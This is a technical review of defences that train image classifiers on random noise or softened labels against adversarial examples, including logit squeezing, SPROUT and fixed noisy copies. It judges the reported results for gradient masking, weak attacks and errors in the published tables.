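On CIFAR-10, squeezing scored 11 points higher than adversarial training under the default attack but 5 points lower under the strongest one. Mosbach's group plotted the loss around test images and found that the low-compute methods had distorted it, a form of gradient masking that left many local maxima where PGD can get stuck. For some images, only rare starting points led to an adversarial example.

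A single run of SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points, also failed to reveal the problem. It left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy. A distorted loss surface can misdirect attacks that use estimated gradients as well as those that use exact ones.

### The logit gap and the gradient gap

A year later, a group at the University of Maryland returned to the idea with stronger penalties, larger networks and a theory of why it should work. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, started from a linear approximation. Let $m(x)$ be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of some other class. If the logits change linearly with the input, the smallest per-pixel change that makes the other class win is

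$$\epsilon_L = \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1}$$

The numerator is the logit gap, the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds the other class's. The denominator is the gradient gap, the sum over all pixels of the absolute difference between the gradients of the two logits. It measures how fast an attacker can reduce the logit gap. A defence can widen the logit gap, shrink the gradients, or align the gradients of the two classes so that any change to the image moves both logits together.

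One might expect adversarial training to widen the lead. Shafahi's group found that it narrows the lead but shrinks the gradient gap much more, so the ratio rises. They then asked whether forcing the logits or their differences to be small would shrink the gradients too, without any attacks. Logit squeezing is one way to do it. Label smoothing is another, and it replaces the usual label, which gives probability 1 to the correct class, with a softer one:

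$$y_{\text{warm}} = y_{\text{hot}} - \alpha\left(y_{\text{hot}} - \frac{1}{N_c}\right)$$

where $N_c$ is the number of classes. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.2$, the correct class gets a target of 82% and the others 2% each. Shafahi and his co-authors went as high as $\alpha = 0.95$, where the correct class gets 14.5% and the others 9.5% each. A network that matches those targets exactly has a logit gap of only $\ln(0.145/0.095) = 0.42$.

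Small logits give no protection by themselves. Dividing every logit by ten divides both gaps by ten, which leaves $\epsilon_L$ and every prediction unchanged. The method works only if the gradients shrink by more than the lead does, and on MNIST this happened only with noise. Label smoothing alone reduced both gaps and slightly lowered the ratio. With Gaussian noise added, the gradient gap dropped sharply. The explanation that Shafahi's group gave is that a regulariser controls the network only at the training images, and noise extends that control to the space around them. The next table gives their MNIST results at a budget of 0.3, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 where it was used:

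| Training | White-box PGD-40 (%) | PGD transferred from an ordinary network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 11.75 | 89.71 |
| Label smoothing only (α = 0.2) | 0.00 | 29.33 |
| Label smoothing and noise | 76.81 | 89.50 |
| Logit squeezing only (β = 2) | 0.00 | 24.52 |
| Logit squeezing and noise | 79.13 | 89.47 |
| Adversarial training | 93.20 | 96.81 |

Adding label smoothing to noise raised white-box accuracy by 65 points but did not improve accuracy against transferred attacks, where adversarial training did seven points better. One would expect this if the softened labels mainly made the network's own gradients less useful to an attacker. The result doesn't prove that, because attacks transferred from an ordinary network are weak.

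The retest by Mosbach and colleagues is stronger evidence. They trained an MNIST network with logit squeezing, using the same noise size and nominal penalty strength as one of the networks from Shafahi's group. Under 40-step PGD, the two networks scored almost the same, 70.6% for Mosbach's and 72.44% for Shafahi's, but Mosbach's scored only 5.0% under the tuned attack. Shafahi's group does not cite that result, and their white-box MNIST tests used the same 40-step attack that had already proved misleading. Shafahi's MNIST figures are therefore probably far too high.

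The CIFAR-10 results are harder to judge. At 8/255, a large network trained with logit squeezing and noise scored 52.30% under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.84% for the adversarially trained model of Mądry's group. Its clean accuracy was also higher (90.49% compared with 87.25%). Shafahi and colleagues tested this network for masking. Nine random restarts lowered its accuracy only to 49.86%. With PGD on the C&W loss, which compares logits directly, accuracy fell from 49.73% at 20 steps to 42.36% at 100 and 40.94% at 1,000. They conceded that the network was less robust than the adversarially trained one under this attack, so their own evidence contradicts the claim to beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They did not report attacks that combined many steps, many restarts and a search over step sizes, as Mosbach's group did to break logit squeezing.

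Other results in the paper also suggest masking. One label-smoothed network scored 53.93% when PGD maximised cross-entropy and 40.68% when it used the C&W loss, so the first attack missed many adversarial examples. The squeezed network lost 20 points between FGSM and 20-step PGD, compared with 10 for the adversarially trained one. A small gradient at the clean image can mean that the decision boundary is far away or that the loss is flat at the image but steep a little further out, and $\epsilon_L$ cannot distinguish between these cases.

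The evidence for label smoothing without noise is weaker. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that it improves robustness to FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool and C&W on several datasets without increasing training time. But Zantedeschi's group had found that it made their network easier to fool, and Kannan's group measured 1.6% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that attacks generated on an ordinary network fooled a label-smoothed network but not two adversarially trained ones. It concludes that smoothing makes the gradient misleading but does not remove the adversarial examples.

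### SPROUT

The most elaborate defence of this type came from researchers at UCLA and IBM. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Progressing Robust Training*, combined noise with two ways of softening labels and named the method SPROUT. One of these is Mixup, an existing technique that blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x = (1-\lambda)\,x_i + \lambda\, x_j, \qquad \tilde y = (1-\lambda)\,y_i + \lambda\, y_j$$

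The other is a form of label smoothing that the program learns during training. Instead of spreading the leftover probability evenly over the classes, it keeps a vector $b$ with one positive number per class and adjusts $b$ to make the labels as hard as possible for the current model. For each batch, the program takes these steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the images.
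2. Blend pairs of noisy images and their labels with Mixup.
3. Draw each training label at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities, with parameters $(1-\alpha)\tilde y + \alpha b$.
4. Change the weights to lower the loss, and change $b$ to raise it.

The method has a minimum and a maximum, like adversarial training, but the maximum is over one short vector that all images share, so a single extra gradient step per batch is enough. (The algorithm listing in the paper swaps $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, that would make the labels almost independent of the image, so it is probably a misprint.)

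SPROUT's speed claim is well supported. SPROUT took 272 seconds to train VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, for ten epochs on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training took 147 seconds, adversarial training 1,327 and TRADES 1,933. SPROUT is about five times as fast as adversarial training and takes nearly twice as long as ordinary training. By default, it starts from a network that has already gone through ordinary training, and these times exclude that earlier training.

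The robustness claim is much more surprising. On a Wide ResNet, SPROUT scored 64.32% against 100-step PGD with ten starting points and a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), compared with 56.01% for TRADES and 44.98% for the model from Mądry's group. If its score held under AutoAttack, SPROUT would have come close to the top of the late-2020 RobustBench leaderboard without computing any attacks during training. However, the paper's appendix gives 61.18% for what appears to be the same test.

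Cheng and her co-authors trained VGG-16 with each part of SPROUT separately and in combination. The results at the same budget, in percent, were:

| Training | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 12.44 | 9.46 |
| Mixup | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Uniform label smoothing | 15.36 | 5.12 |
| Learned label smoothing | 29.64 | 9.77 |
| Mixup and learned smoothing | 17.53 | 7.97 |
| Noise and Mixup | 41.88 | 40.29 |
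| Noise and learned smoothing | 55.27 | 53.79 |
| All three (SPROUT) | 62.64 | 58.93 |

Adversarial training scored about 36% on the same network. Cheng and colleagues call the gain from Gaussian noise alone "marginal" by comparison. They credit the learned smoothing with most of SPROUT's robustness, but the score for smoothing alone drops by two thirds when the attack runs for 100 steps instead of 20. They also describe the three gains as roughly additive, but under PGD-100 they are not, since the three separate scores add up to 19% and SPROUT scored 59%.

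As in the Maryland experiments, no single component helps much on its own, but accuracy under attack rises sharply when noise is combined with any kind of softened label. Mixup was useless alone, yet adding it to noise raised accuracy under PGD-100 by 31 points. When Mosbach's group properly tested this kind of gain on MNIST, they found it was mostly gradient masking, which is a good reason to doubt the gain here too.

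SPROUT passes some checks that squeezing failed. Its accuracy was stable between 100 and 500 attack steps, and ten restarts lowered it by less than four points on the Wide ResNet. The transfer test that Cheng's group offers is weak evidence against masking, because attacks from an ordinary network lowered the accuracy of SPROUT, adversarial training and TRADES by only one to three points each, so the ranking mostly follows clean accuracy. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, SPROUT was less accurate than a faster version of adversarial training at all but the smallest budget, scoring 25.98% against 32.96% at a budget of 0.015. Cheng and her co-authors suspect that they had not tuned SPROUT well for that network.

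SPROUT was tested with PGD and C&W attacks but not with AutoAttack, and the other three proposals predate AutoAttack. SPROUT's code is public, so it would be easy to settle whether the robustness is real by running AutoAttack and searching over PGD step sizes. Until someone does, its lead over adversarial training is best treated as unproven.

### Noise without softened labels

Gaussian noise alone gives a small gain in accuracy under white-box PGD, according to the groups that combined it with other methods. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, Kannan's group measured about 25%, up from almost zero. Shafahi's group got 2.90% with a noise standard deviation of 0.3, 11.75% with 0.5, 13.68% with 0.7 and only 1.85% with 1.0, so increasing the noise helps only to a limit. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 9.46% in the SPROUT ablation. Uniform noise at 8/255 gave no gain in Robey's experiments, but the SPROUT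 noise has a standard deviation 5.5 times as large. All these figures come from ordinary PGD settings, and a tuned attack would probably lower them.

The benefit against transferred attacks is more credible, since masked gradients in the defended model can't affect an attack computed on a different model. In Shafahi's test, noise alone gave 89.71% accuracy against such attacks on MNIST. But an attacker who also trains a substitute model on noisy images may do better than one who uses an ordinary network, and such an attack is plausible once the defence is public.

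Some developers also add noise when the trained model is in use. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared many such defences and found that the type of noise mattered much less than its size. This weakens the case Zantedeschi's group made for Gaussian noise in particular. When the attacker ignored the defence, adding noise to the inputs of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network restored its accuracy from 0% to about 85%. An attacker who accounted for the noise and had unlimited computation could bring accuracy back to zero. Attacks built against strong Laplace noise also worked well against the other defences, so the attacker did not need to know which one was in use.

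Dziedzic and Krishnan concluded that such defences offer almost no robustness to adaptive attacks unless the network is also trained with the noise. This favours noise training, but their most robust noise-trained network, RobustNet, adds noise before every convolutional layer and keeps it on at test time, and noise at the input alone protected less. When they averaged the attack gradient over ten noise draws, RobustNet's accuracy fell by about 10% compared with standard PGD, and further averaging made little difference. They took this as a sign that the randomness hides useful gradients, so some of RobustNet's remaining accuracy may not be real robustness.

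Adversarial training still beat RobustNet against PGD, but RobustNet did better against C&W. Combining the two gave more robustness to both attacks than adversarial training alone, but requires all the computation of adversarial training.

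## Ten fixed random copies of each image

In the image defences of 2017 to 2020, noise alone gave small gains, and large gains appeared only when the developers also softened the labels or penalised large logits. In *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy*, Chernyak, Raj and colleagues (2021) reported large gains without changing the labels or the loss. They made ten noisy copies of every training image before training began and reused them in every epoch. By their figures, this roughly matches adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and far exceeds it on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. This is the most direct test of fixed perturbations, but there are good reasons to doubt its results.

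### The ball loss

Ordinary training aims to get the right label for each image. Chernyak and colleagues wanted the same label for every image that differs from the original by at most $r$ in each pixel. They call this region a ball, although the per-pixel limit makes it a cube. The ball loss is the average loss over the region, which training with fresh noise also minimises. They estimated it from the fixed copies of each image.

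Fresh noise estimates this average better than fixed copies do. Chernyak's CIFAR-10 networks trained for 700 epochs, so one fresh draw per epoch would sample 700 points around each image, while ten fixed copies sample only ten. The theory therefore gives no reason to fix the noise. If fixed copies do protect better than fresh noise, the protection must come from something other than a low ball loss.

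For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Chernyak and colleagues mostly used uniform noise with $r = 16/255$, twice the attacker's budget of 8/255. In the linear example, doubling the noise range only lowers FGSM's advantage from a factor of 96 to 48, so the copies still almost never come near the worst direction. For MNIST, they used uniform noise of up to 0.3, equal to the attacker's budget, and also tried Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3.

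Chernyak's group trained a large Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 on SVHN (for 300 epochs), and a small network with two convolutional layers on MNIST (for 50 epochs). The random draw of the copies could affect the outcome, so they drew five sets of perturbations per experiment and trained a separate network on each. On CIFAR-10, the five networks turned out very differently.

### CIFAR-10

The next table shows the mean and standard deviation of white-box accuracy across five networks, in percent, at a budget of 8/255. The last column gives the figures Chernyak and colleagues quote for the adversarially trained model from Mądry's group.

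| Attack | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00 ± 0.23 | 90.01 ± 1.13 | 91.56 ± 0.51 | 87.30 |
| FGSM | 50.69 ± 3.13 | 57.84 ± 6.50 | 64.09 ± 2.66 | 56.1 |
| PGD-20 | 16.13 ± 4.96 | 30.84 ± 5.05 | 46.41 ± 8.00 | 45.80 |
| PGD-40 | 11.05 ± 3.97 | 25.56 ± 4.87 | 43.25 ± 9.96 | not given |
| PGD-100 | 7.77 ± 3.00 | 21.77 ± 4.71 | 40.76 ± 11.16 | 45.05 |

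More copies help against these attacks. Accuracy under PGD-100 rises by about 14 points from one copy to five, and by another 19 from five to ten. It hadn't levelled off at ten, and Chernyak's group expected more copies to raise it further.

With ten copies, the five networks average slightly higher accuracy than adversarial training under PGD-20, but four points lower under PGD-100. The paper's claim to beat adversarial training rests on the best of the five, which it reports at 51.92% under PGD-100. Even that is lower than the figures it quotes for TRADES (55.13%) and for a method that adds 500,000 unlabelled images to adversarial training (62.14%).

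It is also doubtful that 51.92% is a measured accuracy, because it equals the average plus exactly one standard deviation (40.76 + 11.16). The same is true, to the second decimal, of seven of the nine different "best" figures in the paper's main CIFAR-10 results. Seven matches are too many to be a coincidence, so someone probably calculated these values from the averages. The best network did beat the baseline, since five runs with this average and spread must include one of at least 45.7%. Its lead may have been under one point or as large as the paper claims.

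The paper's results for this network are also inconsistent. One table gives 58.93% under PGD-7 and 55.51% under PGD-20, and another gives the same two numbers under PGD-20 and PGD-40. Clean accuracy is 92.07% in one place and 91.77% in another. Someone probably copied the numbers into the wrong columns, and these discrepancies don't change the PGD-100 figure.

A developer can't count on getting the best of five networks. Finding it means training all five and attacking each one, and if the attack is weak, the developer may pick the wrong network.

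The title's claim of a minimal effect on accuracy depends on the comparison. The ten-copy networks reach 91.56% accuracy on clean images, which is four points higher than the adversarially trained model but four points lower than Chernyak's own ordinary network, at 95.79%. Increased robustness doesn't explain this loss, because the one-copy networks lost even more clean accuracy and gained hardly any robustness.

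### SVHN

The SVHN results look stronger and vary less. Average accuracy under PGD-100 was 20.89% with one copy, 57.10% with five and 67.80% with ten, and with ten copies the standard deviation was only 1.45 points. Chernyak and colleagues then compared their best networks with published figures for adversarial training:

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | PGD-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 copies, noise up to 16/255 | 93.73 | 69.62 | 69.61 |
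| 10 copies, noise up to 8/255 | 94.13 | 74.30 | 74.23 |
| 20 copies, noise up to 16/255 | 94.28 | 80.32 | 80.21 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry's method) | 87.40 | 48.40 | 47.50 |

The narrower noise did better than the wider noise at ten copies, so doubling the attacker's budget was not essential here.

These accuracies are surprisingly high. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), which contains the noise-training results that Robey later included in his thesis, tested several kinds of adversarial training on SVHN at the same budget. The best of them, TRADES, reached 54.89% under PGD. Training on twenty random copies would therefore beat it by 25 points without computing any attacks. In the same paper, training on fresh uniform noise of up to 8/255 reached 2.08%, compared with 74.23% for Chernyak's ten fixed copies with noise from the same distribution.

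Differences between the two groups' training settings and attacks are unlikely to explain a gap of 72 points, and so is the fact that the 74.23% comes from a selected network. Either fixing the noise has a huge effect on robustness, or Chernyak's attack missed most of the adversarial examples.

### Fixed noise against fresh noise

Chernyak's group also compared fixed and fresh noise themselves, on CIFAR-10. Some of their networks trained on noisy images only, and others on clean images as well. The fixed-copy networks in this comparison had the clean images too. The results, in percent, were:

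| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-40 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 95.79 | 46.38 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Fresh uniform noise | 95.17 | 51.61 | 8.19 | 5.68 | 4.23 |
| Fresh uniform noise and clean images | 95.70 | 62.53 | 19.71 | 5.68 | 4.23 |
| Fresh Gaussian noise | 96.11 | 58.41 | 2.78 | 1.56 | 0.57 |
| Fresh Gaussian noise and clean images | 95.00 | 62.00 | 25.54 | 22.39 | 20.30 |
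| Ten fixed copies (average of five) | 91.56 | 64.09 | 46.41 | 43.25 | 40.76 |

FGSM is nearly useless as a test here because even the undefended network kept 46.38% accuracy under it but almost none under PGD. Training with fresh uniform noise gave 4.23% accuracy under PGD-100, while training on ten fixed copies with noise from the same distribution gave 40.76%.

The two rows for fresh uniform noise have identical values under PGD-40 and PGD-100, although they differ by more than 11 points under PGD-20. Two different networks are unlikely to match to the second decimal under both attacks, so one pair of values is probably a copying error. The error is more likely to be in the second row, because otherwise that network's accuracy would fall by 14 points between 20 and 40 steps and then barely change between 40 and 100.

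The comparison has a more serious flaw. In each epoch, a network with ten fixed copies trains on ten noisy versions of every image, while a network with fresh noise apparently trains on one. Chernyak and colleagues say they kept the same settings across experiments unless noted, so the fixed-copy networks probably made about ten times as many weight updates from noisy images. Their advantage could come from the fixed noise, the extra training, or both.

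Comparing fresh noise with a single fixed copy removes this difference and most of the advantage. Under PGD-20, one fixed copy gave 16.13%, with a standard deviation of about five points, and fresh uniform noise with clean images gave 19.71%. Under PGD-100, fresh Gaussian noise with clean images gave 20.30%, well above the 7.77% for one fixed copy and close to the 21.77% for five. The Gaussian noise had three times the variance of the uniform noise, so this second comparison is less exact. Still, these results give no evidence that fixing the noise helps when each image has only one noisy version per epoch.

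A fair test would give the fresh-noise network ten new draws per image in every epoch, but Chernyak's group did not report one. Robey's probabilistically robust networks come fairly close to this test, since they trained on several fresh draws per image at every step. They scored 0.71% under PGD on CIFAR-10 and 3.11% on SVHN. Their noise had half the range and their training objective was different, but these results make it unlikely that extra draws alone would bring the fresh-noise network near 40%.

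### Why fixed noise might do better

Chernyak and colleagues suggest that fresh noise makes the training loss vary too much because the network practically never sees the same example twice, but they didn't measure this variation. Fresh noise also isn't hard to learn from. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford's group trained on fresh noise about four times as strong fitted the noisy training images almost perfectly. If variation were the only problem, averaging over several fresh draws at each step would also reduce it.

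There is no geometric argument for fixed copies either. Ten random perturbations of an image span only ten of its 3,072 dimensions, and on average about 0.3% of the squared length of the attack gradient lies in that span. A network that learned to ignore all ten directions would still be vulnerable to attacks in the other directions. It could become robust only if what it learned from one image carried over to many others, and fresh noise would give it more directions to learn from.

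Chernyak's group also measured how much random noise changes the loss on test images. Ten random perturbations of up to 16/255 changed it by 0.036 on average for the fixed-copy network and by 0.6 for the ordinary one. They concluded that the loss around test images is flatter after training on fixed copies. That is probably correct for random directions, but Robey's probabilistically robust network was also stable under random noise and still failed under attack. A comparison with a network trained on fresh noise would have been more useful, because it could have shown whether fixing the noise makes the loss any flatter.

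A less favourable explanation is that the network memorises the copies. After hundreds of epochs on the same ten noisy copies of each image, it can become extremely confident about them, which flattens the loss and can mask the gradients. More copies and longer training could extend the flat areas around each image, so measured robustness would rise with the number of copies even if the adversarial examples remained. Nobody has shown that this happened in Chernyak's networks, but it would explain why fixed noise looks so much better than fresh noise under PGD.

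### Signs of gradient masking

The clearest warning is in the MNIST results, where white-box PGD-100 reduced accuracy the least even though it was the strongest attack and should have been the most damaging. At a budget of 0.3, Chernyak's network classified 99.49% of the digits correctly under PGD-100, 98.89% under FGSM and 98.40% under a black-box attack.

The accuracy of 99.49% under attack is also implausibly high. Ordinary MNIST networks score about that on clean digits, so 100 steps of PGD seem to have had no effect. In the retest by Mosbach's group, the adversarially trained network kept only 88.0%. Training on fresh noise from the two distributions that Chernyak and colleagues used gave at most 5.23% in the experiments by Robey and by Shafahi's group. The most likely explanation is that the network's overconfidence masked its gradients. An attack on the logits, such as PGD with the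 C&W loss, would have tested this.

On CIFAR-10, stronger attacks reduce accuracy more, as they should, but accuracy keeps falling as PGD runs for more steps. The ten-copy networks averaged 52.22% under PGD-7 and lost another 11.5 points by 100 steps. Between PGD-20 and PGD-100 they lost 5.7 points, while the adversarially trained model lost less than one. The attack had evidently not converged at 20 steps, and it may not have converged at 100.

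Accuracy also varied more between networks as the attack grew stronger. The standard deviation was under 3 points with FGSM and over 11 with PGD-100, although clean accuracy barely differed. Chernyak's group took this as evidence that drawing a good set of perturbations is important. It could equally mean that adversarial examples are harder for PGD to find in some networks than in others, in which case the "best" network would be the one where PGD misses the most. Stronger attacks could distinguish these explanations.

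Results at larger budgets also hint at masking. Under PGD-20, the accuracy of Chernyak's networks fell steadily up to a budget of about 5/255 and more slowly beyond that, while the accuracy of adversarially trained models kept falling at about the same rate. An attacker with a larger budget can use every perturbation that a smaller budget allows and many more, so accuracy must eventually approach zero. A curve that flattens early may mean the attack is failing to exploit the larger budget.

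On SVHN, average accuracy with ten copies was 67.80% at both 20 and 100 attack steps. This is only mild reassurance, because accuracy also stays stable when an attack gets stuck. Many random restarts helped Mosbach's group break logit squeezing, but Chernyak's group reported no restarts and no AutoAttack result. The adversarially trained model in their CIFAR-10 comparison has since been tested with AutoAttack, and its accuracy fell by only about one point, to 44.04% on the RobustBench leaderboard.

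The transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 are the most encouraging part of the evidence. Chernyak and colleagues attacked the ten-copy networks with PGD-100 examples from three kinds of source network:

| Source of the adversarial examples | Accuracy of the ten-copy networks (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.20 |
| Adversarially trained network | 73.94 |
| Other ten-copy networks | 65.23 |

Mądry's model scored 64% under black-box transfer attacks, so fixed copies may protect about as well against an attacker who can't see the weights. The comparison is rough because the source networks differed. The lowest figure is also an upper bound, because if ten-copy networks mask their gradients, PGD finds poor adversarial examples on them, which also do less damage to other networks. A fixed-copy network trained the same way but attacked through its logits would be a better source of adversarial examples.

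### The cost of ten copies

Chernyak and colleagues describe their method as "computationally equivalent to the vanilla adversarial training", reasoning that computing a PGD attack on an example takes as much computation as adding one noisy copy to the dataset. But one noisy copy takes roughly as much computation as a single attack step, and a full attack has many steps. Per image and epoch, training on ten copies takes the equivalent of 30 forward passes and PGD-10 training takes 23, so the method saves no computation per epoch.

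The number of epochs makes it much more expensive. In experiments tuned for speed, *Fast is better than free* (2020) used 40 epochs for PGD training and 30 for FGSM training, compared with Chernyak's 700. The totals per original image are:

| Training | Epochs | Units per epoch | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fixed copies | 700 | 30 | 21,000 |
| PGD-10 training | 40 | 23 | 920 |
| FGSM training | 30 | 5 | 150 |

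By this count, ten fixed copies take about 23 times as much computation as PGD-10 training and 140 times as much as FGSM training. Training five networks to pick the best would multiply the fixed-copy total by five. Chernyak's group may not have needed all 700 epochs, and they did not report results for shorter runs. But to match the computation of 40 epochs of PGD-10 training, the fixed-copy network would have to finish in about 30 epochs. Elsewhere, they list longer training time as a disadvantage of the method, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of equivalence.

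Training on one fixed copy takes little compute, at 3 units per epoch or 6 with the clean image, but it leaves only 7.77% accuracy under PGD-100. FGSM training takes 5 units. *Make Some Noise* (2022) reports 46.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for FGSM training that starts from a random point, under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts at the same budget of 8/255. FGSM training therefore gives more measured robustness than ten random copies do on average, under a more thorough attack and with about as much compute as one copy.

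### The lack of a retest

No other group appears to have published a retest of the fixed-copy method. The closest large comparison is *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 models on seven datasets, including MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. It compares six forms of adversarial training with methods designed for robustness to random noise, including plain training on uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise.

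Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually outperformed the noise-based methods against both attacks and random noise, with little or no extra computation. The noise-based methods had higher clean accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test performance. The benchmark does not include fixed copies as a separate method, so it can't directly refute Chernyak's results. But it makes them harder to believe, because fixed copies would have to succeed where noise from the same kinds of distribution generally does worse than adversarial training.

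## Image networks of different architectures

Most groups that tested noise training on images used convolutional networks, but each chose its own, so their results may differ because of the network as well as the noise. Training several kinds of network on the same noise would separate the two effects, and two studies come close to this. One used two convolutional networks on handwritten digits, and the other used three networks of a newer type on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Two comparisons from 2021 also covered transformers, but neither trained on random pixel noise, so they show only which features of a network affect its robustness in general.

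### LeNet-5 and AlexNet-8

In *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Training Data Perturbations*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on MNIST: LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, and AlexNet-8, which has five convolutional and three fully connected layers. Each training set combined the 60,000 clean digits with 20,000 perturbed ones. They built 24 sets with Gaussian noise and 24 with FGSM. Every perturbation in a set had the same Euclidean length, and the lengths ranged from 0.5 to 12 across each group of 24. On a 28 × 28 image, a length of 12 is about 0.43 per pixel, and the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 per pixel corresponds to a length of 8.4.

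They tested every network on clean digits, digits with Gaussian noise and digits attacked with FGSM, using all 24 lengths for both kinds of perturbation. The next table gives average accuracy in percent over the training sets in each row. The FGSM rows are split where accuracy under attack stopped rising.

| Network | Perturbed training images | Clean | Noise | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Gaussian noise | 89.1 | 86.6 | 32.2 |
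| AlexNet-8 | Gaussian noise | 98.6 | 94.7 | 31.5 |
| LeNet-5 | FGSM, length up to 8 | 98.7 | 91.7 | 73.7 |
| AlexNet-8 | FGSM, length up to 7 | 98.7 | 89.4 | 68.1 |
| LeNet-5 | FGSM, length 8.5 to 12 | 87.2 | 75.0 | 67.6 |
| AlexNet-8 | FGSM, length 7.5 to 12 | 98.5 | 77.9 | 84.6 |

Neither network exceeded 40% under FGSM at any noise level. Even 40% is a weak score, because the test includes many small perturbations. A network that got every digit right up to a length of 4 and every digit wrong beyond it would score 33%. Training on FGSM images brought LeNet-5 above 80% at lengths from 4 to 8.5, and AlexNet-8 at lengths from 4 to 10.5.

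The noise and the attack had the same length here, so size does not explain why the noise failed. By the square-root law, an attack on a linear classifier with 784 inputs can move the score 28 times as far as typical noise of the same length.

Stronger training noise raised accuracy under attack. The rank correlation between noise strength and accuracy was 0.984 for AlexNet-8 and 0.730 for LeNet-5. (Wang and colleagues call the LeNet-5 correlation weakly significant because their table gives its p-value as 3.347, which is impossible. With 25 networks, a correlation of 0.730 has a p-value of about 0.00003, so the table probably omits a factor of $10^{-5}$.) But the gain was tiny. In another experiment, networks trained with up to half of the digits mislabeled averaged 32.2% and 32.8% accuracy under FGSM, as good as the noise-trained networks.

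The two networks differed mainly in how reliably they trained. AlexNet-8 fitted every noisy training set almost perfectly, and its accuracy on noisy images rose from below 90% to nearly 100% as the training noise grew. LeNet-5 often failed to fit its training data, and when it did, its accuracy on clean digits fell too. Wang and colleagues suspect that it got stuck in poor local optima because they kept the settings chosen for clean training. A lack of capacity is an unlikely cause, since LeNet-5 had the most trouble at noise lengths between 1.5 and 6.5 and tended to fit stronger noise better. The researchers also fixed the random seeds, so different seeds might have led to failures at other noise levels.

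Wang's group also trained networks on a mix of noisy and FGSM images. Accuracy under attack then depended on the strength of the FGSM images and hardly changed with the amount of noise. For AlexNet-8, accuracy on noisy test images rose with more training noise and fell with stronger FGSM images, so each kind of training image helped mainly against the same kind of perturbation.

The 80% figures probably overstate how well FGSM training works. The developers prepared the FGSM images before training instead of recomputing them as the weights changed, and they tested with the same one-step attack. The attacked test digits also seem to be a fixed set, which would mean they were not computed against each network under test. If so, the poor result for noise is a little surprising, because Shafahi's noise-trained MNIST network did well against transferred attacks. Some of the difference may be because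 Shafahi's noise was stronger than any Wang's group used, and only a quarter of Wang's training images were noisy.

### Transformers and MLP-Mixers

Both of Wang's networks are convolutional. They slide small filters across the image, so they process neighbouring pixels together and treat every position alike. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention, which lets each patch draw on information from all the others. An MLP-Mixer also works on patches but exchanges information between them through fully connected layers.

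*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compared 49 architectures from these three families on ImageNet, with the same image preprocessing and 100 training epochs for each. It then switched 11 training techniques on and off in selected networks. These did not include random pixel noise, and the most similar were Mixup, which SPROUT also used, and AugMix, which blends several randomly distorted versions of an image.

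These random changes affected robustness to accidental damage very differently from robustness to attacks. On ImageNet-C, a test set with 15 kinds of damage such as noise, blur and fog, AugMix raised the robustness score of a ResNet-50 from 41.4 to 44.3 and that of an MLP-Mixer from 26.6 to 40.3. The benefit of random augmentation can therefore depend on the network. Against the worst of several attacks, however, augmentation made most networks less robust.

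Adversarial training made convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers more resistant to attacks, but its effect on clean accuracy differed. Clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 57.8% for the ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and only from 66.6% to 60.1% for the transformer ViT-B/16. When Tang's group trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, clean accuracy rose from 66.7% to 70.0% for the transformer and from 62.6% to 68.3% for the MLP-Mixer, but still fell for convolutional networks. The group concluded that adversarial training is "universally effective" for transformers and MLP-Mixers.

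The rise in clean accuracy probably has more to do with how they trained the transformer than with its architecture. Transformers overfit easily, and the shared training recipe had none of the strong augmentation that developers normally use to prevent this. With that augmentation, the same ViT-B/16 reached 75.1% without any adversarial training, and adding attacked images lowered it slightly to 74.7%. The attacked images in the first experiment may simply have supplied the missing regularisation. (The two experiments also used different training budgets, 16/255 and 0.5/255, so they don't settle the question.)

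The shared recipe exaggerates how much better convolutional networks resist image damage than transformers do. Under that recipe, the transformer scored 30.0 on ImageNet-C, far below the ResNet-50's 41.4. Most of that gap disappears when the transformer is trained with its usual augmentation, which raises its score to 41.5.

### When the recipe looks like the architecture

By 2021, several researchers had claimed that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, pointed out that these comparisons often matched a large transformer against a much smaller convolutional network, and that the two had been trained differently. They instead compared DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights, with ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million. The two scored 76.8% and 76.9% on clean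 ImageNet images.

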